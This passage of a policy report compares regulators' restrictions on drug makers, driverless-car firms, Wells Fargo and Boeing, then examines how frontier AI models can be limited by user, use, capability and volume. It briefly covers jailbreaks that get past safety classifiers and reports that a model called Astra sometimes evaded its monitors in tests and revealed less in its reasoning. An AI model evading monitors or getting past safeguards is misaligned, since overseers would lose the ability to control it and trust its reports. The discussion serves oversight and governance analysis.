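The FDA is conducting its own study, with about 100,000 women who took mifepristone and a similar number in a comparison group. The agency's *Federal Defendants' Status Report* (2026) gives mid-December 2026 as the date for results and March 2027 as the deadline for a report. The FDA will then decide whether to change the REMS.

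Louisiana has sued to bring back in-person dispensing. In April 2026 a federal judge found that the state would probably win but let the FDA finish its review first. The appeals court reimposed the in-person rule on May 1, and on May 14 the Supreme Court blocked that order while the appeal continued. At a September hearing, the appeals judges questioned whether Louisiana had the right to sue (Perrone, 2026, *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue into next year*). Georgetown Law's docket listed no decision by mid-October, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Patients can still receive the drug by post.

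Other courts have criticised the FDA for the opposite reason. Judges in Hawaii and Virginia found that it had not properly justified the restrictions it kept in 2023 and sent the decision back to the agency. A judge in Washington state had already upheld the same decision as reasonable.

FDA acknowledges that the rulings in Hawaii and Virginia require it to weigh statutory factors it had not evaluated when modifying the REMS, and to compare mifepristone with other drugs of similar risk. An AI regulator that lifts restrictions in stages might likewise have to justify every limit it leaves in place when it relaxes one.

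### How sponsors have gained

A restriction can protect the company it binds by letting that company control who obtains the product. Drug companies have used this control to delay generic competition.

To win approval, the maker of a generic drug must usually test it against the original, which takes hundreds or thousands of doses. It can normally buy these from a wholesaler. If a REMS limits supply to certified pharmacies, the generic maker has to ask the original drug's sponsor, which has a strong incentive to refuse. Sponsors could say that selling to an uncertified buyer would break the programme's safety rules. The generic maker Mylan sued Celgene in 2014 for allegedly blocking access to samples of thalidomide and lenalidomide in this way. The companies settled in 2019.

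The 2007 law already prohibited sponsors from using ETASU to block or delay a generic, but it gave generic makers no practical way to enforce the ban. The CREATES Act, passed in December 2019, allows them to sue a sponsor that does not supply enough samples on commercially reasonable terms. The sponsor generally has 31 days to supply them. If the drug has ETASU, the generic maker must first get the FDA's authorisation by showing that it will handle the samples safely. A court can order the sponsor to sell the samples, cover legal costs and pay up to the revenue it earned from the drug during the delay. The Act also made it easier for a generic maker to run its own comparable safety programme, so that a sponsor could not stall by dragging out negotiations over a shared one.

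The cap on the payment is sensible for a penalty because it rises with what the sponsor gains from delay, whereas ordinary REMS fines have a fixed ceiling no matter how much the drug earns.

Other companies profited in different ways. Sandoz, which first sold clozapine in the United States, made patients buy its blood-testing service with the drug, at a combined price of about $9,000 a year. The Federal Trade Commission challenged this as illegal tying, and Sandoz agreed to stop. Jazz Pharmaceuticals patented the computer system that controlled distribution of its narcolepsy drug, sodium oxybate. Its listing of one such patent with the FDA delayed a competitor until 2023, when a court ordered Jazz to remove the listing.

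One company has chosen closed distribution without any REMS, which is perhaps the clearest sign that it can be valuable to a drug maker. In 2015 Vyera, founded by Martin Shkreli, raised the price of Daraprim, an old treatment for a parasitic infection, from under $20 a pill to $750. It used restrictive contracts with distributors and pharmacies to keep the drug away from generic makers. In 2022 a federal judge found that Shkreli had broken competition law and banned him from the drug industry for life.

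AI developers could not copy these tactics exactly, because a competitor does not need samples of a model to get permission to sell its own. But if a regulator punished a developer by limiting its model to vetted customers, and let the developer do the vetting, the developer could turn away a competitor or a researcher likely to find embarrassing faults and cite the regulator's order as the reason. Even a freeze on new customers would give businesses that already used the model an advantage over competitors that could no longer get it.

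The regulator could reduce this risk by setting the admission criteria itself and hearing appeals from people the developer rejects. It could also borrow from the CREATES Act by giving qualified outside testers a right to access within a fixed period, and requiring the developer to pay a sum tied to its revenue if it refused. The regulator should estimate the cost to customers before choosing a restriction and measure it afterwards. If most of the cost would fall on hospitals and small businesses, a fine would probably be the better penalty.

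## What happened when other regulators limited a firm's operations?

American regulators have limited where driverless cars may go, how large a bank may grow and how many aircraft a manufacturer may build. The companies mostly stayed within these limits but found it harder to fix the underlying faults. One bank took more than seven years to satisfy its regulator, and a driverless-car company had the same kind of incident again a few months after it thought it had solved the problem. California's treatment of driverless cars is the closest parallel to graduated penalties for AI developers, because the state began with only drastic penalties and later added smaller ones.

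### California's all-or-nothing rules

Companies need permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test driverless cars on public roads, and a further deployment permit to carry paying passengers. Under rules that took effect in April 2018, the DMV could respond to a breach only by suspending or revoking a permit. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, the DMV had acted against only two companies by June 2026. At the peak, 58 companies held permits to test with a driver on board. These figures don't prove that the DMV was reluctant to act, since nobody knows how many breaches there were.

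In October 2021 a test car from Pony.ai, one of the two companies, hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly took away the company's permit. Federal investigators found that tiny rounding errors had made the driving software shut down. They accepted the company's repair, which affected only three cars. The DMV let Pony.ai return by late 2022, but only with a safety driver. Losing the permit was a heavy consequence for a fault the company corrected immediately, though the DMV could not have known the cause on the day of the crash.

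In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run a commercial driverless service around the clock. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders and stalled at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had no power to order a smaller fleet, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Cruise presumably agreed in part because the DMV could have suspended its permits instead.

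Six weeks later, on October 2, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately and with no end date. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver and could apply to have the others reinstated. The DMV acted mainly because it said the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It maintained that Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not told officials about the dragging. The firm blamed bad leadership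 and an adversarial attitude to regulators.

Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the United States. Its chief executive resigned, it laid off about a quarter of its staff, and it never regained its driverless permits in California. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The suspension was therefore probably not the only cause, but it did far more damage than the $1.5 million Cruise agreed to pay federal regulators for incomplete crash reports.

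Shrinking the fleet did not make each car safer, so halving the number of cars would at best halve the number of collisions. The limit also could not correct how a Cruise car behaved after hitting someone, a problem nobody outside the company had identified, and it did not make Cruise open with officials after the crash.

Whether the fleet cut was a mistake depends on what the DMV would have done otherwise. The cut was an improvement if the alternative was to do nothing, because it let the agency respond before anyone was severely injured. But if the DMV would otherwise have suspended Cruise's permits in August, the cut may have done harm, since a suspension would have prevented a Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian in October. The Assembly's paper describes the cut as an alternative to the "more drastic action" of ending Cruise's operations, which suggests that officials had at least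 considered suspension.

### The April 2026 rules

California formally adopted a middle step on April 28, 2026. The DMV can now limit the number of cars a company operates, the area, the types of road, the weather, the speed and the hours. It can also require a safety driver or support staff in the car under certain conditions. Most of these limits change the operational design domain, the conditions in which a company has declared that its cars can drive themselves. The Assembly's paper compares the new powers to the voluntary fleet cut at Cruise. The DMV can still suspend or revoke permits, so it has something close to an enforcement pyramid.

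To have a restriction lifted, a company must submit data to the DMV showing how it has addressed the deficiencies that led to the restriction. There is no minimum term, so a restriction that ends after a quick repair could cost the company too little to deter a profitable breach.

California's new rules for driverless cars combine protection with punishment. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) describes the new limits as measures for when public safety requires them, which would make them protective. But one use it describes looks more like a penalty. Local emergency officials can now order driverless cars to stay out of an area, for example around a fire, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. If its cars violate the order, the company may face permit restrictions or suspension,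 depending on the circumstances.

New companies also have to earn wider permission in stages. They must start with a safety driver, move on to driverless testing and only then apply to carry the public. For ordinary cars, each stage of testing requires 50,000 miles. The DMV therefore has a record of how a car performed under narrower limits before it agrees to wider ones. That record would also be useful when it decides whether to lift a restriction.

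The DMV needed better information to use its new powers, because it had previously learned about cars stalled in traffic only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Companies must now report such stoppages, including whether a car blocked an emergency vehicle, and must report crashes to the DMV whichever type of permit they hold.

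Police officers can issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, but the DMV relies heavily on the company to pass it on. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy. The California State Assembly points out that the notices carry no specified penalty and that it is unclear how police could check whether the DMV had received one. A company could therefore withhold evidence that might lead to a restriction, much as Aegerion gave the FDA a misleading assessment of its own REMS.

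### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, about six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 (NHTSA recall database, 2026). Its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo's internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars handled closures.

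On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported Waymo's statement that its cars drove through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, which helps explain how a rare error could recur so often.

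In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, all of which it owned, so it could install the new software itself. The update was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them higher priority than other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo started the update on June 16, began returning cars to freeways on June 25 and finished updating every driverless car by June 29. Barmann (2026) reported on July 30 in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that customers in Phoenix were getting freeway rides again and that the Bay Area and Los Angeles would follow within days.

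The problem came back in the autumn. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

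On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that these operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV did not restrict Waymo's other operations. The company, which provides more than half a million rides a week across the country, could still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

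The ban has no end date. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle. The DMV will then decide whether the cars can return, and it can keep the ban if it still finds deficiencies.

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One state's restriction can therefore have national effects when the same software drives every car. The company then issued a new recall covering its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. By the end of November, its only remedy was to keep them off freeways while it worked on a repair.

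The DMV based the ban on danger, so the ban is a protective measure, even though it followed repeated failures and probably feels like a punishment to the company.

#### Did the milder step fail?

It isn't clear that California's DMV imposed the earlier limits in May. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes the agency's spokesperson, who referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after May 18 without saying who was responsible for them. In the federal recall report, Waymo attributed the freeway restrictions to its own safety committee and mentioned no order from the DMV. So the recurrence may show more about a company's power to end its own pause than about whether a regulator's mild restriction failed and made a stricter one necessary.

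The pause worked because cars that stayed off freeways could not enter freeway construction zones. The failure came when Waymo returned to freeways with software that had not fully solved the problem. Suspending its permits completely in May would have prevented no more incursions if the suspension had ended at the same time and on the same evidence, and it would also have stopped all rides on ordinary streets.

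It is also hard to tell how much the June update helped. Waymo recorded 13 incursions in April and May and 11 closed-lane incidents in October and early November. The similar totals are discouraging, but the update may still have lowered the rate of incidents per mile, because the fleet had grown and the number of freeway miles in each period is unknown.

Waymo's school bus violations are a second reason to distrust a company's assurance that it has fixed a fault. In November federal regulators began to examine whether Waymo's late-2025 update had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

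A stricter test for lifting the limit would address this better than a harsher initial penalty. The DMV could have Waymo's cars drive through staged roadworks they had not encountered before, then allow a small driverless fleet back at a few locations before letting the cars return to every freeway. Regulators face a similar problem with AI developers, since a software change that blocks known ways of misusing a model may not block new ones.

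The new powers let the DMV ban the freeway trips within a week of the Burlingame incident, before any reported collision. The agency had used its formal powers against Cruise only after a severe injury. The comparison favours the 2026 rules, but it involves only two companies, and Cruise's alleged dishonesty gave the DMV a reason to be severe that it did not have with Waymo.

Neither case tests deterrence well. Waymo had good reason to keep its cars out of roadworks even without a threat from the DMV, and it seems to have failed because the engineering was hard. A penalty can make a company spend more on a repair or wait longer before declaring success, but it can't ensure that the company knows how to make the repair.

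The ban may also make some passengers less safe. Waymo puts its rate of injury-causing crashes at 82% below that of comparable human drivers. If that advantage also holds on freeways, passengers who switch to human drivers may be in more danger than before, while road workers are safer. The DMV would need separate figures for freeways, and for construction zones in particular, to judge the ban's overall effect on safety, because Waymo's figure is an average across all types of road.

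### The cap on Wells Fargo

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the roughly $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened perhaps millions of accounts without customers' permission, and the bank had also charged some borrowers for car insurance they did not need. In 2016, other authorities had fined it $185 million over the accounts. The Fed blamed the board of directors for pursuing growth without making sure the bank could manage the risks.

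The cap limited the volume of Wells Fargo's business. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, but if one part of it grew, another generally had to shrink. To have the cap lifted, the bank had to write plans to improve board oversight and risk management, carry them out to the Fed's satisfaction, and pass a review by an independent third party. The order originally called for that review by the end of September 2018, but the Fed did not lift the cap until June 3, 2025.

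Bank of America's growth gives a rough idea of what the asset cap cost Wells Fargo. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, Bank of America's assets grew by about 43%, from $2.28 trillion to $3.26 trillion, while Wells Fargo's stayed just below $2 trillion. At Bank of America's pace, Wells Fargo would have finished the period about $800 billion larger. It earned roughly 1% on its assets in 2024, so the extra assets might have earned it another $8 billion a year by then. This is only an illustration, because some customers would have left after the scandal anyway and the bank could still develop services that needed few assets. But even a small fraction of that is far more than the 2016 fine.

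The cap also hurt some customers. When the pandemic began in 2020, businesses needed emergency loans, but the cap left Wells Fargo with little room to make them. That April the Fed excluded loans under two government relief programmes from the cap, on condition that the bank gave up the profit from them. An AI regulator that exempted emergency services from a volume limit could likewise require the developer to serve them at cost.

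The evidence of reform is mixed. Wells Fargo replaced its chief executive and much of its board, and by 2025 regulators had closed more than a dozen other orders against it. But in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered it to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and bank accounts, and some of that misconduct had continued after the cap began. The bank evidently did not reform quickly, despite seven years of lost growth. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether it had reformed by 2025, because American bank regulators keep most of their examination findings confidential.

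### The cap on Boeing

A panel covering an unused door opening blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight on January 5, 2024. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the panel during a factory repair and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, grounded 171 similar aircraft for inspection. On January 24 it let them return to service but barred Boeing from raising 737 MAX production above 38 a month.

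The FAA grounded the aircraft that might already be unsafe and capped production to stop Boeing from building aircraft faster than it could check them. It said it would keep the cap until Boeing had resolved its quality-control problems. It also put more inspectors in the factories, gave Boeing 90 days to produce an improvement plan and agreed on measures to track, including how much work employees had to finish out of sequence.

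In October 2025, after 21 months, the FAA raised Boeing's production limit to 42 aircraft a month. It had inspected the production lines and decided that Boeing could make the increase safely. Raising a limit in stages lets a regulator check that quality holds before it allows more. Waymo's return to freeways gave much less opportunity for this.

For much of that time, the cap had no direct effect on output. Boeing slowed production to fix its problems, and then a strike closed its main factories for more than seven weeks in late 2024. It delivered only 265 aircraft of the 737 family that year, or about 22 a month. Airlines received aircraft late and cut their growth plans, but most of that delay would have happened without the cap. The cap probably affected Boeing more by obstructing its plans for later growth, and by limiting output once production reached 38 a month in mid-2025.

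Any improvement in quality is therefore difficult to credit to the cap, because inspections, new managers, pressure from airlines and the slower production could all have helped. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found in 2025 that Boeing had not given its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that the FAA's inspections and enforcement had been ineffective before the accident. A regulator that missed repeated faults before a restriction has to improve its inspections before anyone can trust its decision to lift the restriction.

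### Comparing the cases

| Company | What went wrong | Limit | Who monitored it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, August 2023 | Cars blocked traffic and emergency crews; one hit a fire engine | Half the fleet, by agreement | The DMV, with little routine data on stalled cars | Suspension after a car dragged a pedestrian |
| Waymo, May 2026 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | No freeway trips | Waymo's own safety committee, according to the company | Waymo resumed after a software update; incidents recurred |
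| Waymo, November 2026 | More incursions after the update | No driverless cars on California freeways | The DMV, using evidence from Waymo | Still in force at the end of November 2026 |
| Wells Fargo, 2018 | Unauthorised accounts and weak oversight | No growth in total assets | The Federal Reserve and an independent reviewer | The Fed lifted it after more than seven years |
| Boeing, 2024 | A door panel left the factory without its bolts | 38 aircraft of the 737 MAX family a month | FAA inspectors in the factories | The FAA raised it to 42 after 21 months |

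The limits on Waymo stopped the dangerous activity itself, while those on Cruise, Wells Fargo and Boeing restricted size or output. The existing cars, accounts and aircraft therefore still needed separate checks. An AI regulator would also have to choose between blocking a dangerous capability and capping a developer's growth.

The Boeing and Wells Fargo cases also show that a restriction can last a long time when the regulator decides when to lift it. That may be reasonable if the company keeps failing its reviews, but it can equally mean that the regulator is slow or has set an unclear standard. Publishing the tests in advance and reporting the results at fixed intervals would help outsiders tell which is the case.

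None of these cases has a proper comparison group, and each regulator had advantages that most AI regulators lack. The DMV issues the permits that driverless cars need, the Federal Reserve supervises banks continuously, and the FAA can send inspectors onto the factory floor. A regulator without such access could still order a frontier developer to limit its model, but it would have to rely largely on the developer to find out whether the limit was working.

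## Can a frontier model be restricted by user, use or capability?

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict who uses the model, which capabilities they can access and how much they use it, and the leading developers already do this voluntarily. Restricting the purposes people use it for is harder, because an attacker and a defender may send the same request. Almost none of these limits work once a model's weights are public, and a limit on customers does not stop the developer's own staff from using the model.

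### From a list of tools to working products

O'Brien and colleagues took much of their 2023 taxonomy from a list of safety controls that Shevlane and others published the same year. By late 2026, every category had some counterpart in commercial practice.

| Category in the 2023 taxonomy | Tools it lists | Counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Blocking or admitting named people and groups | Vetting for the most capable cybersecurity models |
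| Frequency of access | Caps on prompts, calls to other software, end users or applications | Limits on each customer's requests per minute |
| Capabilities and features | Output filters, shorter memory, no fine-tuning, less autonomy | Safeguard classifiers, with a weaker model as a fallback |
| Uses | Bans on high-stakes applications, single-purpose versions, fewer tools | Usage policies that developers back with monitoring |
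| Shutdown | Withdrawal from the market, powering off, destruction, a ban on redeployment until an independent review | Suspension of accounts and retirement of old versions |

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of twenty ways to govern a model while people are using it, based mainly on documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had published by May 2026. Fifteen of them, including all seven that enforce a limit, use technology already in commercial production.

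That rating shows only that the technology exists. How well a mechanism works depends on whom it has to stop. Ansari judged 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against the most capable users, and none against a state that runs the model on its own infrastructure. These are one researcher's judgements rather than test results. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five.

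### Checking who the user is

Under verified access, the developer links each approved account to a set of permissions. Anthropic now sells one model in two forms this way. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that need the model for security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes. Because the underlying model is the same, Anthropic can move a customer between them by changing the safeguards.

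OpenAI made a similar choice in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. By August, its Daybreak programme offered vetted defenders two tiers of access, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red provides models trained specially for cybersecurity to customers whose authorised work includes testing whether a flaw can be exploited.

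OpenAI tested the tiers on its own set of advanced cybersecurity requests. Its general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. The Blue tier removes the filters around the model, but the model still refuses most of these requests because of its training, so OpenAI had to train a separate version to complete them. A regulator that ordered a capability restored to certain customers might therefore have to wait for a new model.

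The test shows how sharply a developer can separate groups of users. It cannot show whether the vetting keeps attackers out.

The newest specialised model is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, 2026. Customers apply for it through Daybreak, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI has also restricted access to a single general-purpose model by capability. When it prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out a plan to give the public the model but open its advanced cybersecurity capabilities first to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue.

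Vetting involves more than checking identity documents. Daybreak customers also sign legal attestations, accept monitoring and keep to approved uses, and since September individuals have had to protect their accounts with a hardware security key. Even so, a genuine security professional may be testing a system without its owner's permission. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether their work is authorised. The fentanyl programme had the same gap because it accepted doctors' statements about their patients without checking them.

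#### Location and nationality

Developers can refuse accounts from countries they do not serve, and OpenAI publishes a list of the countries it serves. But a user can make their connection appear to come from another country, or ask a colleague in a permitted country to send the request.

Some location controls restrict where a request is processed, not where the person sending it may be. Anthropic, for example, lets customers choose whether its computers process their requests in the United States or anywhere in the world, which helps a customer that must keep its data in one country. Ansari found that processing records show where a provider admitted and routed a request but do not prove which hardware ran it.

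Nationality is even harder to check. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company had no reliable way to verify it in real time, so when a June 2026 order targeted foreign nationals, the company suspended two models for everyone. A regulator that wants a narrow restriction should define the permitted group by facts the developer already records, or give the developer time to collect new ones.

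### Limiting the purpose

Developers usually limit uses by contract. They ban certain purposes in their terms, check customers' requests for breaches, and act against the accounts responsible. Ansari notes that Anthropic's usage policy provides for slowing an account down, then suspending it, and finally terminating it. A regulator could require a developer to apply this small enforcement pyramid to customers who use a model for purposes the regulator has banned.

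Developers can also limit what a model will do for particular users without closing their accounts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can make the model refuse more kinds of requests from people flagged as high risk. Under a restriction order, a developer might apply that stricter setting to everyone except vetted customers.

A ban on a type of customer is easier to enforce than a ban on a use that the request does not reveal. If a regulator barred a model from running power stations, the developer could look for energy companies among its business accounts and ask how they use the model. The developer could also supply what O'Brien and colleagues call a narrowed model, a version fine-tuned for one application that is less useful for anything else.

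Monitoring also depends on records that customers often prefer developers not to keep. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have none of their content retained. Google's standard period is 90 days. An investigator who learned of a forbidden use four months later might find that the records had been deleted.

OpenAI has treated this as a reason to withhold some models. When it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, it warned that it might limit access for customers with zero data retention and those using third-party platforms, according to the website Botcrawl. A regulator could similarly require longer retention only for restricted uses. That would still expose some customers' private material to inspection, so the order should state who may read it and for what purpose.

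### Filtering requests and answers

Safeguard classifiers limit a model's capabilities without changing the model. Anthropic's classifiers examine a conversation as it happens and intervene when a request or an answer appears to involve dangerous cybersecurity work. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Fable 5, the June 2026 version, also had classifiers for biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

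Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier will then usually obtain only the harmless material in the margin. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

#### What happens when misuse is rare

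The following numbers are invented. Suppose users send a model 100 million requests, of which 10,000 are malicious. A classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the benign ones.

| Request | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Benign | 1,999,800 | 97,990,200 | 99,990,000 |
| All | 2,009,700 | 97,990,300 | 100,000,000 |

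The classifier blocks almost every malicious request, but only about 0.5% of the requests it blocks are malicious, because benign requests outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one. Catching the 100 malicious requests it misses would barely change that share. For half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the classifier would have to block only about 0.01% of benign requests, a rate about 200 times lower than its current one.

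A regulator should therefore not treat the number of blocked requests as a count of attempted attacks, and a developer should not close an account because of one block. Repeated blocks are better evidence of an attack. If the classifier's mistakes were random, a harmless user would have an eight-in-a-million chance of being blocked three times in a row.

However, the mistakes fall repeatedly on people such as security engineers, who may be blocked all day because their ordinary work resembles an attacker's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

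Verified access can reduce this problem. Suppose security professionals sent 1.5 million of the wrongly blocked requests in the example, and the developer vetted them all and exempted them from the filter. Wrongful blocks would fall to about 500,000, and the malicious share of blocked requests would rise to about 2%. The benefit would shrink if attackers passed the vetting or took over a vetted account.

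#### Sending the request to a weaker model

When safeguards flag a harmless request by mistake, the user loses less if the developer passes the request to a less capable model instead of blocking it. At launch, Fable 5 sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A regulator could use this kind of routing as a mild restriction, since customers keep a working service and lose only the frontier model's extra ability in one field. It protects the public only if the weaker model is safe to use in that field.

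The average hides large differences between users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that Fable 5 fell back to the other model 100% of the time on the ProgramBench test. A customer with similar work would effectively have bought the weaker model. The article also reported that professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it said it would notify users when a request was blocked. A regulator should require such notices so that customers and inspectors know what the restriction is doing.

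#### How filters fail

People can sometimes word a request so that a classifier misses it, which is known as jailbreaking. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks that unlock one narrow behaviour from universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. It reported at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it thinks making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

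A safeguard that blocks 99% of harmful requests may prevent less than 99% of the harm, because a casual attacker gives up after a refusal but a determined one can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Monitoring an account across many requests helps, because a string of failed attempts is easier to recognise than a single clever one.

A developer can replace a filter without retraining the model, as Anthropic did after the June order, though the new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often. Training can change the model's own behaviour, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without erasing its ability to produce them. An order to "remove" a capability should therefore specify the test that the model must pass.

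### Removing tools and capping volume

A model that can only write text is less dangerous than an agent that can run programs, browse the web and send messages. Developers can remove those tools, require a person to approve certain actions, or confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where its programs cannot affect other systems. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest resetting a model's sessions after a set number of exchanges.

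A developer can withdraw a tool more firmly if it runs the tool itself. OpenAI offers its own sandbox for agents, which it could close to restricted customers. For some of its tools, Anthropic supplies only the format in which the model issues commands, and the customer provides the computer that carries them out. A customer who lost access to such a tool could write software that extracts commands from the model's ordinary text and runs them. To prevent this, the developer would have to filter the text as well.

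A limit on a model's autonomy is more secure if the system lacks permission to take the forbidden action than if the developer relies on reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI monitors all tool use by Astra outside the company for signs of misbehavior, which it says requires significant computing power. But in tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, and it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning.

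Request volume is the simplest thing to restrict because developers already count requests for billing. In May 2026, Anthropic allowed 50 requests a minute on its lowest usage tier and 4,000 on its fourth. Rate limiting is the only enforcement tool in Ansari's study that is never rated inadequate against any type of adversary. Even a well-resourced customer has to send requests through the platform that counts them.

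A rate limit that is hard to evade may still prevent little harm. A limit of 50 requests a minute allows 72,000 a day, which is ample for someone who needs only a few good answers. Rate limits are more useful against harms that depend on scale, such as mass-produced propaganda or thousands of agents attacking networks at once. An attacker can spread the work over many accounts, so a limit on each account also requires an identity check that links accounts with the same owner.

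A freeze on new customers avoids that problem and is easy to verify. But the developer's existing business customers can still add users of their own, unless the order counts those users too.

### Where restrictions do not reach

#### Open-weight models

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune away the refusals its developer trained into it. Ansari separates these internal safeguards from controls outside the model, such as a classifier on the provider's computers or the power to suspend an account. The outside controls can survive fine-tuning if the provider still runs the model, but there is no provider to operate them when someone runs the weights on a private machine.

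Open-weight models can also weaken restrictions on other models. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose closed model has run safely for months behind careful filters. Then another firm's model weights leak, and people use the leaked model to devise attacks on the filters faster than the company can fix them. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but shuts its model down completely because the leaked model could help attackers break into those customers' accounts. A regulator that restricts one model should consider whether freely available models could help people get round the restriction or replace the restricted model.

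#### Resellers and shared accounts

Restricted models also reach people through other companies' products. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes security firms that build its cybersecurity models into their products and services. OpenAI vets the security firm, but the firm's customers may never deal with OpenAI. This arrangement quickly extends the benefit to organisations that could not have qualified alone, but the vetting works only as well as the firm controls its product.

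Cloud platforms can enforce a limit if required to. Google's platform, for example, asks customers to consent explicitly to special terms before they use Claude Mythos or Fable, and it has procedures for revoking access. A restriction order should set one standard for all such platforms, since customers refused by one would otherwise go to a less strict one.

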